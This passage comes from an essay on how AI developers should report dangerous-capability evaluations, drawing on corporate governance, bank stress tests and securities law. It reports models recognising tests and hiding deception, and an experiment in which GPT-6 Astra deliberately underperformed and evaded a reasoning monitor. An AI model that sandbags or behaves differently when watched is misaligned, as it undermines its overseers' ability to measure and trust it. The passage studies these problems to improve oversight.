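- a description of how it monitored and reviewed the company's risk management and controls;
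- a declaration on whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date;
- a description of any material controls that did not work effectively, what the company has done or will do about them, and what it has done about problems it reported earlier.

The last item makes the declaration much more informative, because a board that found a serious failure cannot comply with the provision by describing only its review process. The fixed date also matters, because a developer's safeguards can change from week to week, and a statement that they were effective is hard to test unless it gives the date and the version.

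The board decides for itself which controls are material, and nobody audits its declaration. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* explains that the auditor only has to read the declaration and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what the auditor learned during the audit. An auditor who finds an inconsistency must raise it with management. This is much less work than checking every control, but it still gives someone from outside the company who knows its workings a reason to object to a false claim.

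### What companies write when they have to write something

The FRC reads a sample of annual reports each year, so its reviews show what companies write when they must address a subject but have a lot of freedom over what to say. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) found that 25 of the 130 companies sampled did not state clearly, or at all, whether they had reviewed the effectiveness of their internal controls. The existing Code already asked for such a review, but readers of those 25 reports could not confirm that it had taken place.

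The same report describes a few companies whose outside reviewers had concluded that the board effectively promoted the company's culture, but the companies gave no evidence for this. An outside review adds little to a report if readers get only the verdict, and the same is true when a developer writes that external experts tested its model and were satisfied.

In 2025, the FRC checked how many companies in its sample of 100 mentioned a standard for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditors. The standard was written for the 350 largest companies, and the 2024 Code extended it to smaller ones. In the sample, 63 percent of companies from the FTSE 100 (the 100 largest) and 51 percent from the FTSE 250 (the next 250) mentioned it, compared with 29 percent of smaller companies. Most of the companies that mentioned the standard said only that they complied. A few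 gave details, such as changes to the committee's terms of reference or plans to use the standard when choosing the next auditor.

A year later, every FTSE 100 and FTSE 250 company in the new sample mentioned the standard, which had by then become part of the Code. But Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that many still said only that they had complied, without explaining what had changed or how the standard had influenced the committee's work. A rule that requires AI developers to "address" dangerous capabilities could easily have the same result, with every developer mentioning them and many explaining little.

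The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) finds a similar weakness in reporting on board decisions. Companies too often said what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. The number of companies departing from at least one provision of the Code rose from 25 to 39 out of 100. The FRC does not regard this as a problem in itself and is more concerned about the quality of the explanations, which was inconsistent.

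Encouragingly, 92 companies in the 2026 sample described preparations for Provision 29, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's second *Corporate Reporting* (2026) article, a number of companies had already disclosed weaknesses in their controls before they were required to. The FRC also found that the most effective reports were not necessarily the longest. Length is also poor evidence of how informative an AI model report is, although a 200-page report may be more informative than a 20-page one.

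### The case for keeping findings private

The Council of Institutional Investors stressed that shareholders generally do not expect a board to reveal the details of individual directors' evaluations. Davis and Whitehill wrote more broadly that investors generally do not expect the specific details of any board evaluation. Both mainly wanted to know whether the board had a serious process for improving itself.

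Companies that withhold the findings of board reviews do so mainly to keep directors candid. A director who thinks the chair dominates meetings may tell a colleague in confidence, but is unlikely to write it down if shareholders and journalists will read it. McDonald's, for example, has a third party compile directors' answers to protect their anonymity. If publication makes directors less honest, shareholders could end up with a worse board. Companies also worry about lawsuits, since a court may order them to hand over the records of a review.

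British boards have published general findings from their reviews for years without naming individuals, which suggests that companies should be careful about what they publish rather than publish nothing. But some of the bland reporting that frustrates the FRC may be needed to keep reviews candid, because a board that must publish its findings can choose to write harmless ones.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is much weaker for tests of AI models. A benchmark score does not depend on anyone's willingness to criticise a colleague, and publishing it does not embarrass a particular person as publishing a director's appraisal would. The argument still applies to some extent where a test relies on human judgement. Experts who rate a model's usefulness to an attacker may be more cautious if their names will be published, and an engineer who thinks the testing was rushed may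 not say so in a public document. A developer can deal with this by publishing the ratings without names and keeping internal discussions private. For example, readers can learn from the disagreement among the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 without knowing who they were.

Both kinds of review raise fears of lawsuits. An internal result showing that a model can help attackers would be useful evidence for someone suing the developer after an attack. Withholding that result would protect the developer without benefiting the people who were harmed. The more serious worry is that developers would run fewer tests if every bad result increased their legal risk, which is a good reason to combine a duty to publish with a duty to test.

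The allowance for keeping technical details secret is the part of company reporting that applies best to AI developers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FRC has confirmed that Provision 29 does not require companies to publish commercially sensitive information or specific details of their technical cyber controls. Companies must still declare whether their material controls worked. An AI developer can report that testers got past a safeguard without publishing the prompt they used.

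The two cases also differ in who bears the harm. A shareholder chose to buy the shares, can sell them, and can judge the board by the company's profits and share price as well as by its evaluation. A hospital whose network goes down after an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer, has no vote on its directors, and has no advance sign of trouble comparable to a share price. Investors may reasonably be satisfied with a description of the process because they have other evidence of the outcome, but people outside an AI company often lack that evidence and so need the results.

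### Do fuller audit reports inform investors?

Auditors' reports used to be very short. Auditors stated in largely standard wording that the accounts gave a true and fair view, or in rare cases that they did not. Since 2013, auditors of larger UK-listed companies have had to describe the risks of error that most affected their work, how they responded to those risks, and how large an error had to be before they considered it material. Some went further. In its report on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts, KPMG also said whether it considered management's estimates cautious, balanced or optimistic.

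If an auditor's report contains new information for investors, the share price should move more than usual when the report comes out, and trading should increase. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom*, compared companies that had to use the expanded report with companies that did not. They found no reliable evidence that the longer reports changed investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality.

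*Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) found that investors already knew about most of the risks that auditors described, because companies had disclosed them in earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and calls with analysts. For example, a mining company's shareholders probably know that its accounts depend heavily on the value of its mines before the auditor tells them.

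US auditors began a similar practice in 2019. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) also found no significant market reaction, but it did find that companies changed the notes to their accounts that the auditors had referred to. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019) found signs of better financial reporting after the UK change. For instance, companies became less likely to report profits that only just met analysts' forecasts, a common warning sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Gutierrez and colleagues, however, found that audit quality did not change, so the evidence is mixed. It is still plausible that managers take more care over an estimate when they expect the auditor to write about it.

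These results suggest that longer reports are not necessarily more useful. Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Key Updates* (2026) describes new UK audit standards, effective from 15 December 2026, that are meant to shorten auditors' reports and remove boilerplate. The standards also require auditors of companies that follow the Code to explain how those companies' controls affected the audit.

However, the findings probably understate the value of publishing AI test results. Investors had many other ways to learn about the risks that auditors described, whereas people outside an AI company usually don't already know the result of a private test of an unreleased model.

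### What happened when regulators published bank stress tests

Bank stress tests are a closer comparison, because the regulator produces new information about a danger that outsiders cannot measure themselves. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is roughly a bank's assets minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses.

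In early 2009, investors did not know which American banks could survive the financial crisis. Regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Each bank estimated its losses over two years under two scenarios, and supervisors then challenged and adjusted the estimates. In the harsher scenario, house prices fell by 22 percent in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010.

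The regulators published the method on 24 April and the results on 7 May. The 19 banks stood to lose about $600 billion in the harsher scenario, and ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. The report gave each bank's expected losses by type of loan, so investors could compare banks and question individual figures. By November, nine of the ten had raised enough.

*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) examined share prices around these dates. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need more capital, but not how much each would need. Shares of banks with unexpectedly large gaps fell relative to the others. A list of passes and failures would therefore have told investors little they didn't already know, because most of the new information was in the amounts.

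Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) also studied later American tests, in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. They measured how far each bank's share price moved, up or down, beyond what the wider market's movements would explain. Prices moved significantly more than usual when results came out, and trading increased. The effect appeared to be larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no sign that the published results had discouraged investors from doing their own research.

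Publication deserves only part of the credit for calming the crisis. The US Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so investors who read about a shortfall knew that somebody would fill it. Bad news about an AI model might cause more alarm if the developer has no plan to deal with it, which is one reason to publish the remedy along with the result.

European regulators published less at first. Their 2009 test covered 22 banks, and they released only combined figures, which showed that the group as a whole had enough capital. Combined figures can hide a weak bank among strong ones. In 2010, they published results for 91 individual banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July, but the Irish government needed an international rescue in November, largely because of the country's banks.

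The 2011 European bank stress test came with thousands of figures for each bank, including how much it had lent to each government. Analysts who thought the official scenario was too gentle on Greek debt could recalculate the results with their own assumptions. But this detail did not make up for a gap in the test, which measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses and did not directly test whether they could keep borrowing. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably in July and had to be broken up in October after it lost access to funding.

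The German bank Helaba withdrew from the 2011 EU bank stress test shortly before publication because regulators would not count part of its capital. It then published its own figures, which put it above the pass mark. An AI developer can do this more easily because it usually chooses its own tests and pass marks.

Even a well-designed test can become less informative with repetition. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses projected for banks in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. If investors can predict this year's result from last year's, publishing it gives them little new information. The same is true of publishing a safety benchmark result when every new model scores close to its predecessor.

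### Should the test itself be public?

A tester can publish a result without publishing everything about the test. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to project banks' losses. Since 2020, the results have helped set how much capital each large bank must hold, so they are worth billions of dollars to the banks. In 2019, the Fed began to publish more about the models, including the losses they predict on hypothetical sets of loans, but it did not publish the models in full.

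Banking trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it was setting binding requirements with undisclosed models and had not given the public the chance to comment that US law requires. They also complained that a bank's requirement could change sharply from one year to the next, and the bank could not tell whether the cause was its own loans, the scenario or an error in the Fed's model. In October 2025, the Fed's board proposed to publish both its models and its scenarios for comment. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of supervision, opposed the plan.

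The main objection is that banks could adjust their business to do better on the test. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a loss of 6 percent on one kind of loan and 3 percent on another, but in a crisis both would lose 6 percent. A bank with $100 billion of the first kind could switch to the second. Its projected loss would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion, and it would need less capital, but it would still lose $6 billion in a crisis. If every bank made the same switch, they would all be exposed to the same mistake. Banks might also stop developing their own models and copy the Fed's, and then nobody would notice its errors.

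*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines the stress test that a US regulator used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. The regulator published the model in full as part of a formal rule, then left its equations unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed. That was a large part of the reason the model badly underestimated defaults. The regulator still classed both companies as adequately capitalised in the summer of 2008, and the government took control of them that September. Publishing a model as a formal rule makes it slower to update, so openness may have contributed to the failure.

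The banks' complaint is also reasonable. An undisclosed model can contain errors that outsiders would have caught, and a company subject to a requirement has a strong claim to know how the regulator calculates it. The regulator could compromise by publishing its method and past results but keeping next year's scenario secret until the test begins.

The risk of tuning is at least as great for AI, since a developer can train a model directly on questions like those in a test. That risk justifies keeping test questions from developers, as CAISI did with its private software test. It is a much weaker reason for a developer to keep secret the tests it ran itself, because the developer already has the questions and can tune its model to them whether or not the public sees them. The developer may still want to keep the questions out of later models' training data, but that is no reason to withhold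 how many questions there were, what they covered, how the developer marked them or how the model scored.

### Half-truths and silence in US securities law

American investors who lose money because a company withheld bad news often sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits false statements about material facts, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's statements misleading. The US Supreme Court decided how this applies to silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024).

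Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, the United Nations shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell by about 41 percent. Moab, an investment firm, sued. It argued that another regulation, known as Item 303, required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its business, and that the company had committed fraud by leaving this one out.

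The court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information. A pure omission is saying nothing about a subject when the silence implies nothing in particular. Investors can still sue over half-truths, which are accurate statements that leave out something the listener needs to understand them correctly. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

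Companies can still face legal action for omissions after the decision. The US securities regulator can act against a company that breaks Item 303, and a separate law makes companies liable for leaving required information out of the document they file when they sell new shares to the public. The court did not decide whether silence could violate the other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices.

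In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. A reasonable investor would expect some proper inquiry behind such a statement. "We believe Model K is safe to release" could mislead in the same way if the developer had tested only an early version.

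In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy that may have caused some users to lose their sense of smell. Doctors had told Matrixx about such patients, but the company publicly called these reports unfounded and suggested that studies had shown the product did not cause the problem, though it had done no such studies. The Supreme Court let the case continue and rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of harm are material only if there are enough of them to be statistically significant. An AI developer therefore could not safely assume that a worrying result is immaterial because it came from a small test.

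Suppose that Model K's developer has sold shares to investors and that its cyberattack test went badly. Its legal position under Rule 10b-5(b) would depend heavily on what it chose to say:

| Public statement | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Nothing about cyberattacks or safety | A pure omission, so investors have no claim under this part of the rule |
| "We take safety seriously" | Probably too vague for investors to rely on |
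| "We tested Model K's cyberattack capabilities before release" | Possibly a half-truth, if a reasonable investor would take it to mean that the test found nothing serious |
| "Our testing supports our decision to release Model K" | A stronger case for a half-truth, because the undisclosed result bears directly on the claim |
| "Model K exceeded our cyberattack threshold, and we released it with the following safeguards" | Much safer, provided that the description of the safeguards is accurate and leaves out no important failure |

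The bare statement that a test took place is the hardest to classify, because only some readers would infer that the model passed. A court would look at the context, such as whether the sentence appeared in a list of reasons to trust the product. Investors would also have to show that the result was material, that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.

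These rules give a cautious lawyer reason to recommend either silence or full disclosure over anything in between. A developer that does not want to publish a bad result is legally safer if it never mentions the test. Silence was also the better choice in the earlier calculation, where the reader was sceptical. Securities law therefore discourages misleading statements that a test took place, but does not require informative ones. Any general duty to publish test results has to come from other laws, such as the newer statutes on AI.

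Rule 10b-5 also protects only people who buy or sell securities. If Model K helped someone shut down a hospital's network, the developer's shareholders might have a claim over the undisclosed test, but the hospital would need a different law to sue under.

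## Describing the scope of a test

A court would need to know what a test covered to decide whether "we tested Model K" misled investors, and other readers of a model report need the same facts. Most of these facts fall under the first three groups of STREAM criteria, which cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, and the elicitation. Each omission lets readers make a particular mistake, and some of these mistakes can reverse a conclusion.

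### The threat and the meaning of a score

A developer should start by stating who might misuse the model, what they would try to do, and which of the model's abilities would help them. McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording about a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The sample then justifies a test of laboratory troubleshooting by saying that experts often describe it as a necessary step that takes very specific knowledge. It also lists as a limitation that the questions do not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

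Without this information, a reader may apply the result to the wrong danger. A model that cannot teach a professional virologist anything may still help a beginner a great deal, so a test designed around experts is a poor guide to the risk from beginners. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI safety institute's advice to evaluators, notes that a test may imitate an ordinary user who asks once or an attacker who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways, and that a good result on one does not carry over to the other.

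STREAM also asks developers to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. For example, a developer might decide in advance that a score below 60 percent on a fairly easy test would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and that a higher score would call for more testing. Without a threshold set in advance, the developer could look at the score first and then decide that it is low enough.

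A sample question makes it much easier to judge how a test relates to the threat. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a short summary was enough for full marks. The description would fit questions like "Which treaty banned biological weapons?", where a high score would be almost no evidence of a threat, as well as questions that require the model to find the mistake in a ten-step laboratory procedure.

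One sample question would have settled most of this. The developer could black out the pathogen's name and other sensitive details, and publishing one question out of 33 would barely help later models learn the test. The developer should also say how typical the sample is, because an unusually easy or hard question would mislead readers about the rest.

### Which version of the model

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the one they test may not be the one they release. In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card in which o1 often scored worse than its preview version. According to thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the technology analyst Dylan Patel concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and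 that he was not sure why it had not communicated this better.

In May 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told CNBC that the company had run its tests for severe dangers on near-final versions of o1. He said the later changes were too minor to make the model significantly more capable, so OpenAI did not need to repeat the tests. He also acknowledged that the company could have explained the difference between the tested and released versions more clearly.

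Heidecke may well have been right about the changes, but readers of the card could not check. The confusion made the model look weaker than it was, which embarrassed OpenAI. It could also have falsely reassured people, since early versions are often less capable than the final one.

If a developer tested only an earlier version of a model, STREAM recommends estimating how much the released version differs, which takes little effort. For example, the developer can run both versions on a benchmark where neither scores near the maximum. If the two versions of Model K score within a point of each other, the old results probably still apply, but they may not if the released version scores ten points higher.

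OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, for a model released soon after o1, was clearer about which version each test used. It named two versions and said that red-teaming and two persuasion tests used the near-final one, and that all other results came from the released model. It also said that the two versions shared a base model and differed by small amounts of later training.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 handles versions better still. Unless otherwise noted, every result comes from the final version with its safeguards. For the automated biological tests, which are an exception, Anthropic tested several versions from different stages of training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, then reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model could do, but the scores may come from different versions, so together they may not describe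 the performance of any one version.

Anthropic argues in the card that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than another of its models, Mythos 5, partly because Opus 5 did worse in a protein design trial. It also discloses that the trial used an early version of Opus 5, so readers can reasonably give the comparison less weight.

### Which safeguards were active

Suppose Model K could answer 90 of 100 dangerous questions correctly but refuses 95 of them. It will score about 5 percent, the same as a model that refuses nothing but knows only five of the answers. If someone gets past Model K's refusals, or steals the model and trains them away, it becomes far more dangerous than the other model, and a test run only with safeguards on would not reveal this. A test run without safeguards does not measure how often the released product will help an attacker.

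Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore argue that developers should publish both. The two results together lead to four different conclusions:

| | The safeguarded model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | Possibly safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
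| **Testers find a dangerous ability** | Possibly safe on the developer's own servers, but not to download; the developer must also prevent theft | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

They illustrated this with four models from 2024. To estimate ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that sounded harmless enough for the models to answer. To test refusals, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but got only about 55 and 45 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. Either measurement alone would have made quite different models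 look similar.

With 39 requests, 10 to 15 percent is four to six answers, so the small differences among the three more cautious models mean very little. Bowen and colleagues did not have the versions without safeguards, so they estimated their behavior from outside. They warn against treating the figures as definitive.

A review of published reports found that few companies gave results both with and without safeguards. Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and said it refused more often than earlier models but gave no rate. Google also let customers train the model further on data of their choice, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Meta's public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1 was one sentence, which did not make clear whether the tested version had safeguards. Some of the models that Meta tested for cyberattacks "without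 guardrails" still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version, did not say how low its refusal rate was, and gave no results with safeguards. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

OpenAI did best because its o1 card compared the model with and without safeguards. The same card caused the dispute over versions, so a report can describe one part of a test's scope well and another part poorly.

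The main objection to publishing results both with and without safeguards is that one convincing argument for safety should be enough. If a model cannot help to make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers need practice in measuring safeguards before they depend on them. That is a reasonable argument about planning, but it does not make today's incapable model any less safe. The objection is much weaker now that Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as reaching its own "High" threshold for biological and chemical help. Neither company can argue that these models are too weak to matter, so readers need to know how well the safeguards work. They also need the results without safeguards, to know what would happen if those failed.

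The developer has to restrict access to a version without safeguards, because anyone who stole it would face no refusals. Removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of o1's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher. A developer that tests both versions can report the higher score as its estimate of ability, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.

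Some 2026 reports distinguish what a model can do without safeguards from how the released version behaves. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In a test of online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of running a campaign by itself, and the released version refused to try.

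When a safeguarded model refuses test questions, the report should say how many. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and set 80 percent as the threshold for concern. Astra scored 63 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90 percent, a difference of 16 questions. If Astra had answered those 16 and got them right as often as the other 44, it would have scored about 86 percent, still above the threshold. A report that gave only the first score would have led readers to conclude wrongly that Astra was well below it.

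### How hard the testers tried

Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the test caught 80 percent of the 200 dangerous ones, and a model that tested negative had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose the testers use one simple prompt and no tools, and so catch only 30 percent. They now miss 140 dangerous models and still clear 720 safe ones, so a model that tests negative has a 16 percent chance of being dangerous (140 out of 860). That is not much better than the 20 percent a reader would have assumed with no test, yet the developer could describe both tests in the same words.

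STREAM asks that a report state, for each evaluation, how the testers prompted the model, how many answers they drew, which tools they gave it, and whether they used scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and carry out long tasks). To earn full credit, the report must also give the limits on time and computing, describe the data for any further training, and include example prompts where possible. Techniques like these can each raise a model's score enough to rival a much larger model's, and attackers can use many of them too.

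The number of attempts can change a result as much as a clever technique can. A model that completes a task in 10 percent of attempts will complete it at least once in eight attempts about 57 percent of the time, so a report could use either figure to describe the same performance. If an attacker can keep trying until something works, the 57 percent figure is closer to the real risk.

These details take little space, as Anthropic's account of an RNA design test for Opus 5 shows. The model made eight attempts, with two hours of computing time for its tools, one graphics processor, standard scientific software and a million tokens (fragments of text). In a variation, it also received eight earlier reports by another model, with their scores, and had 24 hours of computing time and two million tokens. Anthropic notes that the results of this variation are not comparable with the human results,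 because the people had no earlier attempts to learn from.

OpenAI's general statement on elicitation for GPT-6 Astra is vaguer. It says that the company tried "a variety of elicitation methods" and that the results are a lower bound on what the model could do. Readers learn that the scores may be too low, but not by how much. None of the three 2025 reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* fully described elicitation either. Disclosing the number of attempts or hours of preparation reveals very little to the attackers or rivals that developers may fear helping.

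### The questions, and how the model answers them

A report should give the number of questions the model answered and, if the developer left some out, how it chose which to keep. On a 33-question test, each question is worth about three percentage points, so a six-point gap between two models may reflect a difference of two questions. Developers' counts can differ. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 322 of SecureBio's virology questions, while Beam's developer counted 279 in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

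The Canadian advice adds the language of the questions and the date they were written. The correct answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" changes over time, so a model could be marked wrong for giving an up-to-date answer.

The form of the answer matters at least as much. In the form of the VCT that SecureBio recommends, the model must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. In an easier form, it only has to pick one correct answer. With five statements, a random guess has a 20 percent chance of being right in the easier form, but only about a 3 percent chance in the recommended form, because there are 31 possible combinations.

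OpenAI used the easier form in its April 2025 report on o3, the successor to o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder form:

| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Every correct answer (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. On the harder form of the test, however, o3 scored nine points higher. The easier form probably didn't show this gain because both models were already near the highest score it allowed. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final set, which may explain some of the difference. The 22 percent average for human experts comes from the harder form, so comparing it with a score of 59 percent on the easier form would exaggerate the models' lead.

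OpenAI did not conceal this, since it stated which form it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But few readers would have known that the form could hide an improvement, and OpenAI could have warned them with one more sentence saying that the test might be too easy to separate the two models. In the same report, OpenAI explained a similar choice well, saying it had turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into one with open answers to make it harder and more realistic. By September 2026, it had also switched to the harder form of the virology test.

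### Who marked the answers

For multiple-choice tests, the main risk is a wrong answer key. If 10 percent of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90 percent, and readers may mistake that score for the model's limit. STREAM therefore recommends that developers report who wrote the answers, whether anyone independent checked them, and how questions on which experts disagreed were handled. If the developer helped create the test, the report should explain its role.

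Open-ended answers have to be graded, and graders make mistakes. A strict grader may reject a correct answer given in different units, while a lenient one may accept a confident guess. Suppose Model K answers 60 percent of questions correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects one in five of its correct answers. Its score falls to 48 percent. If the threshold for concern is 50 percent, the grader's errors alone have moved the model below it.

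When people grade the answers, STREAM asks for the graders' number and qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their instructions, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. It also asks whether they knew if each answer came from a person or a model, since knowing may make them stricter with one than the other.

Developers increasingly use another AI model as the marker because it is fast and cheap. These markers have biases, such as a tendency to give higher scores to models from the same family. A report should name the marking model, give an example of its instructions and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. In STREAM's sample wording, three microbiologists re-mark a random tenth of the answers (192 of 1,920), and the developer reports how closely their marks match the model's. The Canadian advice recommends similar spot checks where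 a model counts refusals, because a marker that consistently misreads one kind of answer will push every score in the same direction.

### How much time the model and the testers had

A short test can miss both strengths and weaknesses that appear over a longer period. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's automated biological tests. Anthropic also gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and gave up on part of the goal, and another delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that the shorter tests missed an important difference in how the models handle long projects.

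Developers should also disclose when testers had limited time, because readers could otherwise take the findings as complete. The UK's AI Security Institute examined GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade monitoring before release, and OpenAI's system card states that limited time reduced the depth of the analysis. The institute did not complete its tests in which the model acts over many steps.

### Whether the model recognised the test

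STREAM's first version has no criterion for signs that a model knew it was being tested, although this knowledge can make a result almost meaningless. Suppose a model deceives its user in 20 percent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine out of ten test conversations, the testers will see deception in only 2 percent. If the developer reports both the 2 percent and the rate of recognition, readers have a reason to look more closely at the conversations the model didn't recognise as tests.

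Developers usually look for these signs in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can also check whether the model holds back on purpose. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from four versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and had another model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

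Such checks are becoming less reliable. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor caught nearly all of those made by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour. A developer that reports no signs of recognition should therefore explain how it looked for them.

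### What the developer left untested

Readers tend to assume that a section's heading describes the tests in it. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has a section on chemical and biological evaluations, but all five tests in it are biological. Anthropic discloses this in the card and says it did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, no expert red-teaming for biological ones and no human uplift studies. It explains that these are expensive and that Opus 5 does not go beyond what Mythos 5 can do. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses them to judge the combined biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Either choice may be defensible, but a reader who did not know about it would think the company had run a chemical test.

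The Canadian advice also asks evaluators to state the limits of their results. It asks for much of the same information as STREAM, but applies to any evaluation by any organisation, so it leaves more to the writer's judgement and says the amount of detail should depend on the risk. Its examples of model settings are the version, the prompts and the temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary). STREAM also asks evaluators to report computing limits and attempts to get past safeguards, which makes it the better guide to elicitation. The Canadian advice is broader on conflicts of interest, since it asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A writer describing a cyberattack test, for which STREAM has no dedicated version, could use both.

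The earlier scope disclosure for Model K left out several of these facts. The developer could add them in a couple of hundred words without giving an attacker anything useful:

> We tested whether Model K could help criminals without hacking skills break into a mid-sized company's network. We used the 3 March version, which had no trained refusals. The released version had two more weeks of training and scored within a point of the tested version on a separate hacking benchmark. We did not repeat this test with safeguards. Model K attacked 40 simulated networks with standard hacking tools and no human help. It had ten attempts at each network, and each attempt was limited to eight hours and two million tokens. Our security staff ran the test over two weeks and spent half of that time improving the prompts and tools. An attempt succeeded if the model retrieved a hidden file. A program checked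 this, and our staff reviewed 50 of the 400 attempts by hand and found one error. In 31 percent of attempts, the model's written reasoning mentioned that the network might be a test. We did not test networks with staff defending them, or people working with the model. No outside party checked our work.

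## Reporting the results

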